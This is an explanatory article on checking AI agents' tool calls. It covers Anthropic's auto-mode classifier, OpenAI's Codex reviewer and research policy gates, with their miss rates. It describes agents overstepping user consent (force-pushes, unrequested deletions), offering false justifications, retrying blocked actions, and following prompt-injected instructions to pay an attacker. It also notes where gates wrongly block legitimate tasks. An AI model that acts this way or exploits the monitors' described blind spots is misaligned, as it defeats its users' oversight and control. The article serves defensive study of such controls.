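2. the action only reads, or edits a file in the working directory
                       -> allow it
3. anything else       -> the classifier decides
```

Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's engineers let ordinary file edits through because users can review them in the project's version history and a model call for every edit would slow down routine work. When auto mode starts, the software keeps narrow allow rules but suspends broad ones, such as those for Python, because they would let the most potentially damaging commands skip the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will never be complete.

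The classifier decides in up to two stages. In the first, it is told to "err on the side of blocking" and answers with a single token, yes or no, whether to block the action. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the software sends the model the same input with a different final instruction, which tells it to reason carefully, and the second answer decides whether the action is blocked. The careful reasoning takes more computation, but it happens only for the minority of actions that look suspicious. Because the two prompts are otherwise identical, the computer can also reuse most of its work from the first stage.

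Most of the prompt is a fixed template of instructions for the classifier. The classifier should judge an action by its effect, not its wording, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. It should also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under these instructions, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete a whole batch, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction.

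The template has slots for three lists: the places the organization trusts, the kinds of action to block, and the exceptions. Administrators write the entries in ordinary prose, and Anthropic advises them to write as if they were describing their infrastructure to a new engineer. This makes the policy easy to extend, because an administrator can block "writes to the billing database during month-end close" without first working out which commands would do that.

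### What the classifier can and cannot read

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. The software removes everything else the agent wrote, because an agent can produce persuasive but false justifications, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes tool output, because hostile text usually enters a session through web pages and files. A separate check scans that output for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

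Anthropic's engineers tested other combinations of inputs. When they included the agent's prose and the tool output, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. When they left out all three of the agent's prose, the tool output and the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Leaving tool output out of the classifier's input can cause needless blocks, as Mara's cluster illustrates. Suppose she writes "cancel my job", and her agent lists the queue and proposes to cancel job 4127. The classifier's input contains her message and the cancel command but not the list of jobs, so it has no evidence of how many jobs she has, who owns 4127, or whether the agent found that number in the queue or made it up. The input does show that Mara never named 4127, which is enough reason to block. If 4127 is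 her only job, the block interrupts her needlessly.

Since March, Anthropic has restored some of the facts the classifier was missing. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software now checks the project's status and passes the result to the classifier. It also looks up whether an upload's destination is public or private. Ordinary code gathers these facts, so the agent can't distort them when describing its actions.

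Users can also set limits in conversation. If Mara tells her agent "don't push", the classifier should block any attempt to send code to the shared repository until she lifts the restriction, even though the default policy would allow it. With a policy engine, someone would first have to turn her remark into a rule. But the restriction exists only as text in the session, and Anthropic warns that it can be lost during compaction, when the software condenses older messages in a long session to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in its documentation for users who need a firm guarantee.

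### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. In most sessions, the reason is now just the name of the rule the classifier matched. A longer explanation would not necessarily reflect how the model reached its verdict. A false block therefore usually leads to a single retry rather than ending the session.

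After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. This limit guards against an agent that keeps trying to reach a forbidden result. An unattended run has no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the software still refuses the blocked action but lets the agent keep working, so the limit no longer stops an unattended agent.

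The software also denies an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict. In this respect auto mode is stricter than the airline gates that Reddy and colleagues tested, which let a tool call through when a gate crashed.

### Results by stage

Anthropic's March 2026 results used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but the default is now Sonnet 5. The engineers measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. They measured misses on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

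| | False blocks, real traffic | Misses, real overstepping | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first stage flagged, so it can remove false blocks but can't catch anything new. Going by the figures, it cleared about 95 percent of the first stage's false blocks, but also about 11 percent of the dangerous actions the first stage had caught. Most users would probably accept that tradeoff, since they would soon go back to turning off the checks if one call in twelve were wrongly blocked.

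The 17 percent miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user told an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action later.

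This result weakens the argument, because the main reason to use a model is to interpret what the user authorized. But a fixed rule wouldn't interpret those requests any better. It would either block every force-push, including the ones users had asked for, or allow them all. A team that rarely needs to force-push should probably choose the rule that blocks them.

Anthropic's engineers tried to fix the problem by rewording the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under the current documentation, the user's message must instead name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch, so "You can force-push" no longer clears a block. This leaves less room for misreading but gives up some of the convenience of ordinary language.

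Anthropic says the value of auto mode depends on what it replaces. It considers a 17 percent miss rate a substantial improvement over no checks at all, but calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### The classifier compared with 1,053 people

In August, Anthropic published a direct comparison of the classifier with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

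The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the full comparison follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the tester's review to the classifier's would have caught only six more commands. The testers also blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that came after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each session contained only one planted command, so the decline was measured across different people rather than in the same person over time.

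The testers probably did worse than developers would at work, because they had no code or data of their own to lose. Someone about to run a command on a live customer database may read it more closely. The setting may also have helped the classifier, because the users had presumably said nothing that resembled permission for the planted command, and confusion over consent caused most of the misses in March. Anthropic also commissioned the study, which was about its own product, and published it in the announcement that made the product the default.

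Even so, the gap is wide enough that it would probably remain in a more realistic test, at least for users who have stopped reading the prompts. The study has no comparison with fixed rules. A deny list might have stopped many of the "clearly dangerous" commands, but nobody reports how many. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in those sessions. The result therefore supports replacing an inattentive person with a model, but it gives no reason to prefer a model to a good set of rules.

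Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

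In reported tests, the models resisted most deliberate attempts to mislead them. Anthropic reports a 7 percent miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks and no successes in 720 attempts by Trajectory Labs. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 99.3 percent of synthetic cases in their main attack categories.

### From option to default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. The current version of Claude Code starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, except in organizations that use Anthropic's settings for health data.

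Anthropic's accounts of how customers use auto mode are favorable, but they vary in quality as evidence. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll and benefits software company, included a denial, and presents this as proof that the classifier is useful. It may be, but at a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a one in ten chance of at least one false block. The share of sessions with a denial is therefore weak evidence unless someone checks whether the denials were right.

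The interviews show more about where engineers stop relying on the classifier. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session can change production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all coding work but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Zhou had earlier built a prototype that used a small model to approve about 90 percent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. People make far fewer decisions this way, which might keep them more attentive.

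### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's Codex sets fixed limits on an agent and can have a model review only the actions that would exceed them. By default, Codex can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. A sandbox enforces these limits whatever the agent attempts, so the agent has to request approval to exceed them, for example to download something. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a feature, released in April 2026, that sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

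Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. The exact ratios depend on the task and the organization's sandbox configuration.

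The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped and missed the other 9.7 percent. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI has since superseded, at a low reasoning setting. The miss rate is not comparable to Anthropic's 17 percent, because Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions and OpenAI's were synthetic.

OpenAI's usability figure has a different problem. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with what users had approved in a sample from March 2026, and the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests. If users often approve requests without reading them, as the same article argues, agreement with users is a poor measure of whether the approvals were right, and the figure mainly shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests.

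The reviewer also sees different information than Anthropic's classifier does. It can see the agent's visible messages and tool output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. For Mara's request, it could read the list of jobs and find that two of them belong to her. It would also read whatever the agent had written about its choice, and Anthropic's engineers found in their own tests that reading such text was harmful. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same cases.

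OpenAI handles denials similarly to Anthropic. The software stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can approve one denied action for one retry, but the retry still goes to the reviewer. The reviewer takes the approval into account and may deny the action again.

Trębacz and colleagues write that, compared with traditional security systems, the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". In their tests, the reviewer approved some commands it should have denied, and they don't expect systems of this kind ever to offer deterministic guarantees. The reviewer also never assesses what happens inside the sandbox, so an agent can delete the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to edit without triggering a request for approval.

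### The rules around the model

Neither company leaves authorization to a model alone. OpenAI (2026) describes the limits it places on Codex for its own staff. Administrators list websites that Codex may always or never reach, and unfamiliar ones need approval. Command rules let the agent inspect a Kubernetes cluster without asking. Users can't override administrators' requirements. If too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI advises organizations to adjust the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

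In Claude Code, deny rules apply in every mode, even when the user has turned off permission prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software enforces these rules, not the model. Engineers at Nuro use them to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, regardless of what the classifier decides.

Claude Code has another setting that sounds equally firm but works differently:

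```
permissions.deny       the software compares the tool call with a pattern
autoMode.hard_deny     the classifier reads a description in prose
                       and decides whether the action fits it
```

According to Anthropic, a "hard deny" in auto mode blocks an action even if the user asks for it. "Soft" denials rank below hard ones, and listed exceptions or an explicit request can override them. Cedar gives its forbid rules a similar priority but matches them with ordinary code. In auto mode, a language model does the matching and is instructed to follow the order of precedence. If the model fails to recognize an upload as a data leak, the hard denial of data leaks doesn't take effect.

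A fixed rule can miss a command written in a form its pattern doesn't cover. A pattern for commands that begin with `git push` will catch all of those, but it won't catch `git -C folder push`, which does the same thing from another folder. The classifier could recognize both as pushes. An organization that can't tolerate even one upload to an outside site should block the network connection itself rather than depend on the rule or the classifier.

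## The case for letting the model write or inform the rules

The ownership rule on Mara's cluster can't interpret her message. Anthropic's classifier can, but it sometimes classifies "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared code. A third arrangement uses a model to interpret the text and a fixed rule to make the decision.

These designs differ mainly in when they use the model. The model can translate a written policy into rules once, before deployment. It can write a new policy at the start of each task, based on the user's request. Or it can answer a few narrow questions about each tool call, and a rule then turns the answers into a decision. A model used later in the process has more information about the case, but people have less chance to check its output before it takes effect.

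### Compiling a written policy

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a policy document into rules for a gate. The paper tests the compiler on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, the benchmark for which Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand.

Only one of the compiler's four passes uses a model. PARSE is ordinary code that splits the document into clauses. EXTRACT gives each clause to a language model, which proposes rules of the form "block when ..." and names the tools each rule should guard. The model has to pick the condition from a fixed list. People prepare this list for each domain, along with a small program to test each condition. An earlier version let the model write rules freely, and some were backwards and blocked the very case the policy permits. EXTRACT runs five times because the model may propose different rules each time.

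RESOLVE, which is also code, checks whether each proposed rule could work and repairs or rejects those that couldn't. The compiler then drops rules that appeared in only a minority of the five runs. MATERIALIZE writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and reports every repair and rejection.

The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. But the agent authenticates users by looking them up, either by email address or by name and zip code, and the rule blocked both lookup tools, so no conversation could have got past the first step. A human clerk would have understood that the instruction allowed these lookups.

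RESOLVE can repair this rule without reading the policy. One of its tables lists the tools that can make each condition true, so it only has to remove those tools from the ones the rule guards:

```
extracted:   until the user is authenticated, block
             every tool

repaired:    until the user is authenticated, block
             every tool except find_user_id_by_email
             and find_user_id_by_name_zip
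```

The other checks, also mechanical, compare each rule with the published list of tools and their arguments. Together they found defects in 37 percent of the airline proposals and 13 percent of the retail ones.

| Defect in the proposed rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation before merely reading something | 5 | 0 |
| Tests an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
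| Waits for something no tool can bring about | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed to specific ones | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

After merging duplicates, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks for another batch of proposals, eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. Rules from a stronger model still need checking. A frontier model's version of the airline policy required authentication before any of the 14 tools could run, but the airline domain has no tool for authenticating anyone, so the rule would have blocked every call.

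A rule can pass all of these checks and still have the wrong meaning. In a trial on a telephone company's policy, one clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task, and found that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. This test takes little compute and needs no model, but it depends on having such recordings. It also flags a rule only if the rule would refuse at least 90 percent of the calls to a tool, so a rule that is wrong in one case out of twenty would pass.

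### What the compiled rules prevented

Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, compiled the rules and served as the agent. To avoid grading the gate with its own rules, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set by hand and counted how many of the agent's database changes broke at least one.

| | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353 changes) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
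| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |

The size of the drop depends partly on how one reads the policy, which requires the customer's confirmation before a change. The hand-written rules require a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the rates without the gate are lower, at 36.8 and 13.6 percent, but the gate still reduces them greatly, to 2.6 and 5.3 percent.

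With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, but its success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent. The rise could be due to chance, although the agent also succeeded significantly more often on two, three or four attempts in a row. Retail success went from 52.4 to 50.2 percent, a difference well within what chance could produce. The ten compiled airline rules also did at least as well as the sixteen hand-written ones when each set was used in the gate.

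Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 were breaches of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. It had proposed rules from only eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. The gate allows any action that no rule blocks, including actions that break a clause the model overlooked. Denying by default would avoid this, but the compiler would then need a rule for everything the agent is supposed to do.

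One of the airline rules erred in the other direction, refusing upgrades that the policy allows. The policy says that passengers can't modify basic economy flights, and the compiled rule blocks the tool that changes a reservation's flights whenever the cabin is basic economy. But passengers may still upgrade to a better cabin on the same flights, and the agent uses the same tool for that. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not have exposed it.

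Yu and colleagues discovered this when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model from 2025, review the refusals against the full policy. The model was not a reliable reviewer either. In an audit of the hand-written rules, it disagreed with them 77 times, and in 30 of those cases the records showed that it had a fact wrong. In four of those 30, it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline.

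### Translating policies into Cedar, Datalog and Rego

Other projects translate prose instructions into existing policy languages, which come with their own tools for checking rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a model writes Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a policy document. Cedar's own tools check each draft for syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and a second model judges whether the draft matches the original prose. The first model then revises the draft based on both reviews.

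The test policy had 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Other researchers had turned 23 of them into code by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed 300 recorded runs that had passed these hand-coded checks on ordinary tasks, and the Cedar policies from their pipeline blocked 167 of them. They take this as a sign that the pipeline covers more of the policy than the hand-coded checks do, and it probably does.

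However, only 86 of those 300 runs tried to write to a patient's record, and Cedar blocked 85 of them. A single rule denying every write would have scored slightly better. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so the recorded agents may never have received either instruction. As with the missing approvals in the logs that Kekatos and colleagues studied, the result doesn't show whether an agent that knew the rules could still do its job.

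Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. Their system, FORGE, keeps a graph of which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. A rule can then refer to an action's history:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

One rule denies any action that sends something outside the organization if untrusted material could have influenced the action and it may contain secrets. Other rules pass the labels "tainted" and "has secret" along the graph, for example from a document to a message that summarizes it. The agent can therefore use the email tool after reading a public report, but not after reading both a stranger's document and a confidential file.

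FORGE guarantees that a denied action never runs, as long as every action passes through the gate and the graph is accurate. This guarantee covers the Datalog rules but not their translation from prose, which a model can do. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the text has a rule, and that every rule has a basis in the text. Applied to NOMOS, the first check should have found the two missing retail clauses. The second might not have caught the basic economy rule, because that rule is based on a sentence in the text.

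With translated policies, the average success rate of three frontier models, all since superseded, rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the retail tasks. Some of these rules still depend on interpreting language. For example, one blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for bags, which FORGE has to infer from the conversation.

Many organizations have no policy document to translate, only code, comments and scattered notes. Reparo, a system by Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, collects this material from a software project and has a model write the access policy from it. In one of the projects, a bookstore application, the documentation says that publishers may view their own books, and only the code reveals that "own" means the publisher's name is in the book's "owner" field. A different model reads the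 same material and writes test requests with the verdicts it expects. Across 228 public projects, the generated policies agreed with those verdicts to very different degrees:

| Policy language | Agreement with expected verdicts |
|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% |

The tests were not equally hard, so the table doesn't rank the languages. OpenFGA derives access from relationships, such as "Mara is a member of this group", and 82 percent of its test requests depended on one condition or none. More than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. Models evidently translate simple permissions well but become less reliable as the number of conditions grows, and people most need help with permissions that have many conditions.

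Nearly all of the generated policies passed their language's official validator, including the Rego policies, which disagreed with the tests on about a fifth of the verdicts. Passing a validator is therefore weak evidence that a policy is correct. Agreement with the tests is better evidence, but both models could misread the same comment in the same way. Mostofa and colleagues also had tests rechecked, and sometimes corrected, when a policy disagreed with them, which could raise the agreement. Human reviewers judged 91.5 to 96.9 percent of a sample of the tests correct, depending on the language.

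Policies written by people are not a high standard for a model to beat, since between 41 and 56 percent of the policies the developers had published failed the same validators. In at least one project, however, the only fault was a missing configuration file.

An older experiment suggests that a model's accuracy in writing rules depends heavily on how precise the source is. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) described 47 cloud policies to GPT-4, a model from 2023, and used a solver to compare its versions with the originals. When the descriptions were loose prose, most of the new policies allowed some requests that the original denied and denied some that it allowed. When an engineer rewrote the descriptions in a structured notation, most of the policies were correct. Newer models would surely do better with the prose. But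 the structured notation also helped because the engineer had already done the hard part of the translation, which is deciding what the vague sentences meant.

### A policy for one task

Rules written before deployment have to suit every task the agent might receive. An agent that can send money should do so if its user asks it to refund a friend, but not if the user asks it to summarize the inbox. A fixed rule about the payment tool has to allow payments in both cases or neither, unless it can refer to the request.

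In 2025, Tsai and Bagdasarian proposed Conseca, a framework in which a model writes a new policy for each task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Tsai and Bagdasarian co-wrote, explains the reasoning. The model that writes the policy receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the emails or web pages the agent will read later. Text planted in that material to redirect the agent, known as prompt injection, therefore can't reach the policy. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the policy.

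Progent, by Shi and colleagues, also writes rules for each task that cover the tools and their arguments. Unlike Conseca, it lets a model revise the rules as tool results come in. A solver checks whether a revision narrows or widens the agent's permissions, and the user must approve any widening.

A policy derived from a request can't be more specific than the request. Yu and colleagues reran the automatic version of Progent on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, the benchmark whose logs Kekatos and colleagues replayed. In several tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill or refund a difference without giving the account number. The policy then has nothing to compare the recipient with, so it allows a transfer to any account. All sixteen attacks that got past Progent were on tasks like these.

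For the same situation, NOMOS had a rule from a written policy that allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or that already appeared in the transaction history. This rule stopped all sixteen. But in one task the correct account number appeared only in the bill, so the gate also refused the legitimate payment. Progent's policy was too loose for this task and the NOMOS rule was too strict, because neither the request nor the payment history contained that number.

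| AgentDojo banking | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

The last column, from runs without attacks, shows that per-task policies can also be too narrow. Progent's developers report a much smaller loss, from 79.4 to 76.3 percent across AgentDojo, so the larger loss in the rerun may be partly due to the small model that wrote its policies. The comparison also favors NOMOS somewhat, because Yu and colleagues had already revised their banking policy after seeing it block harmless tasks. With only 16 tasks, the difference between the two systems on harmless work could be due to chance. In other parts of AgentDojo, where agents often have to act on names and addresses they find by reading, compiled rules of this kind reduced task success by as much as 76 percentage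 points.

Tiffany and colleagues tested a simpler kind of per-task policy, a list of permitted tools in the style of Conseca. One user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model left the email-sending tool off the permitted list because the user hadn't asked to send any emails and the tool could leak data. One of the to-do items required a reply, so the task failed. If the model had included the tool, the agent could have written to anyone.

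### Five questions about a $1,500 refund

A model can supply the facts that the rules depend on instead of writing the rules itself. In MetaPermit (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a model answers five multiple-choice questions about every tool call. The rules never change and refer only to the answers.

In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. While the agent looks through her transactions, it reads a note from an attacker called Eve and proposes to send the $1,500 to her. Here are the model's answers for that call, next to those for the payment Alice wanted:

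| Question | Possible answers | To Eve | To Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | true, false | true | true |
| How clear is the goal? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | clear | clear |
| How risky is the action? | high, low | high | high |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | direct | direct |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned | misaligned | aligned |

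The engine goes through the rules from the top and applies the first one that matches:

```
1.  no action requested                         -> DENY
2.  goal incomprehensible                       -> DENY
3.  tool misaligned                             -> DENY
4.  arguments misaligned                        -> DENY
5.  goal ambiguous and risk high                -> DENY
6.  tool only supporting and risk high          -> DENY
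7.  risk low                                    -> ALLOW
8.  goal clear, tool direct or prerequisite     -> ALLOW
9.  anything else                               -> DENY
```

The payment to Eve passes the first three rules because sending money is the right tool for a refund, but rule 4 denies it. The agent learns that the recipient doesn't match the request and tries again with Bob's account. That call matches none of the first seven rules, so rule 8 allows it. A rule about the payment tool alone couldn't have distinguished the two calls without a list of everyone Alice might legitimately pay.

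The answers can combine in 96 ways, and the rules allow eight of them. An administrator can read all 96 in a few minutes, but nobody can read every possible input to a model judge. If the model's reply is missing or malformed, the engine denies the call.

Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer set of longer, more open-ended tasks. The table covers runs in which someone tried to redirect the agent.

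| Model | Tasks completed: no gate | Tasks completed: MetaPermit | Attacks that succeeded: no gate | Attacks that succeeded: MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 62.4% | 50.1% | 26.5% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 62.8% | 53.9% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

Agents using two earlier defenses completed between 26 and 42 percent of the tasks, so MetaPermit is a clear improvement. But the averages obscure large losses on some tasks. With MiniMax-M2.7, completion on AgentDojo hardly changed, from 72.0 percent without the gate to 69.4 percent with it. With Qwen3-235B, completion fell from 45 to 9 percent on AgentDyn's shopping tasks and from 69 to 19 percent on its GitHub tasks. These tasks often require the agent to follow useful instructions it finds along the way. MetaPermit's prompt tells the model to treat any value that appears only in retrieved material as suspicious, which probably explains much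 of the loss.

Ma and colleagues tested the third position directly by giving one model the same information in both cases and comparing its own verdict with the one a rule derives from its answers. The agent completed more tasks when the rule decided. With Qwen3-235B, it completed 29 percent of a sample of tasks under MetaPermit, which applies the rule, and 13 percent when the model returned "permit" or "deny" itself. With MiniMax-M2.7, the figures were 46 and 42 percent. Attacks rarely succeeded under either arrangement.

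They describe the output format as the only difference, but the two prompts they print differ in much more than that. The MetaPermit prompt explains which inputs to trust and defines every possible answer. The other prompt is a few lines long and names two kinds of risk. Some or all of the advantage could therefore come from better instructions, which a model judge could use too. (How steady the verdicts are when the same request is repeated is a separate question, covered in the next section but one.)

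Ma and colleagues also argue that nothing the agent reads can affect the first two answers, because they depend only on the user's request. That would be true if a separate model answered those two questions and saw only the request. In the version they tested, one model answers all five questions at once, with the earlier tool results in its input. When they tried to mislead it, each of the two answers changed in one or two of 95 cases. That is few enough to be noise, and none of the 95 harmful calls got through, but the separation depends on the model following an instruction.

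The separation would be easy to enforce, and some of the questions may not need a model. If Alice gives Bob's account number, ordinary code can compare it with the number in the tool call. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorts its facts this way. Code computes whatever it can from structured records, such as whether an approval is still outstanding. A model supplies only the facts that require reading text, again from a fixed set of values, and simple logic combines the two kinds into further facts. A model also drafts the rules before deployment, and a solver then searches for any combination of facts under which the rules would violate a stated safety property. The solver treats the facts as given, so it can't detect that the model has misread an email.

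### Model judgments inside a rule

Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues built, writes a policy for each task and can also call a model while enforcing it. A policy describes the permitted sequence of tool calls. For Mara's request to cancel her job, it might look like this:

```
list_jobs@jobs . cancel_job(id=PREDICATE(owned_by_mara))

def owned_by_mara(id):
    return any(job.id == id and job.owner == "mara"
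               for job in jobs.result)
```

The dot means "and then", and "@jobs" saves the list for later use. The agent must list the jobs first, and may then cancel one that the list shows as Mara's. It can't cancel a second one, because the sequence has ended. This rule is much more restrictive than permission to use the cancel tool, and the model could write it without knowing any job numbers.

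Sometimes even the sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the first policy only allows the agent to fetch the list, and a model writes the rest of the policy once the agent has the list. This gives the list the same authority as the user's words, which is reasonable if the user controls it but dangerous if other people can edit it.

Code can't decide whether an email is a faithful summary of a document. For conditions like this, the policy can use a yes-or-no judgment from a model that receives only the two texts. The other conditions still apply. If the model wrongly returns "yes", the agent may send a bad summary, but it can still send only one email, and only to the person the user named.

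A wrong "no" from the model can make the task fail. In one case, the user wanted to change the standing order for the rent, and the model rejected the change because the bank's records listed the rent as a one-time payment. The deterministic conditions can also be too literal. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Other policies were too loose, including one that specified which payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money.

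Despite such errors, agents under Sapien completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy, in tests with four recent models from Google and Anthropic. Writing the policy took between 43 and 100 seconds per task, depending on the model.

To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled the agent and that every model judgment embedded in the policy came back "yes". They then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of the attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83 to 87 percent for the lists of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 65 percent, compared with 32 percent. All of this protection came from the deterministic conditions, because the embedded judgments were assumed to approve everything.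 Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of something the agent wrote, which the embedded judgments are meant to assess, but the study doesn't measure how many a working judge would have stopped.

### Errors that a correct engine enforces

Sapien's policy for Mara still allows the agent to cancel either job 4127 or job 4131. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity, noting that if a user asks to "reply to Bob" and there are two Bobs, the policy permits a reply to either. They suggest detecting ambiguous requests and asking the user before writing the policy, but leave this for future work.

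MetaPermit's rules do account for the ambiguity. If the model rates the goal of "cancel my job" as ambiguous and the risk as high, rule 5 denies the call and the agent has to ask Mara which job she means. If the model mistakenly rates the goal as clear, rule 8 lets the agent cancel whichever of her jobs it picked. The engine applies its rules correctly in both cases, but the outcome depends on the model's rating of the goal, and moving the verdict into a rule doesn't make that rating more accurate. Anthropic's classifier made the same kind of misjudgment in most of its misses.

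The fixed rules make the model's mistake smaller and easier to find. The log records that the model answered "clear", so an investigator can see which answer was wrong and rewrite the definition of "clear" or add a rule that every cancellation needs a job number. The model also can't make an exception that the rules don't contain. Ma and colleagues similarly describe their guarantee as covering the architecture, not whether the model's answers are true.

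Like the faulty baggage gate that Reddy and colleagues audited, the NOMOS rule on basic economy will repeat its mistake until somebody corrects it, whereas a model that misreads one request may read the next one correctly. But each of the ten compiled rules is printed beside the sentence it came from, so a person who knows the airline's policy could review them all in an afternoon.

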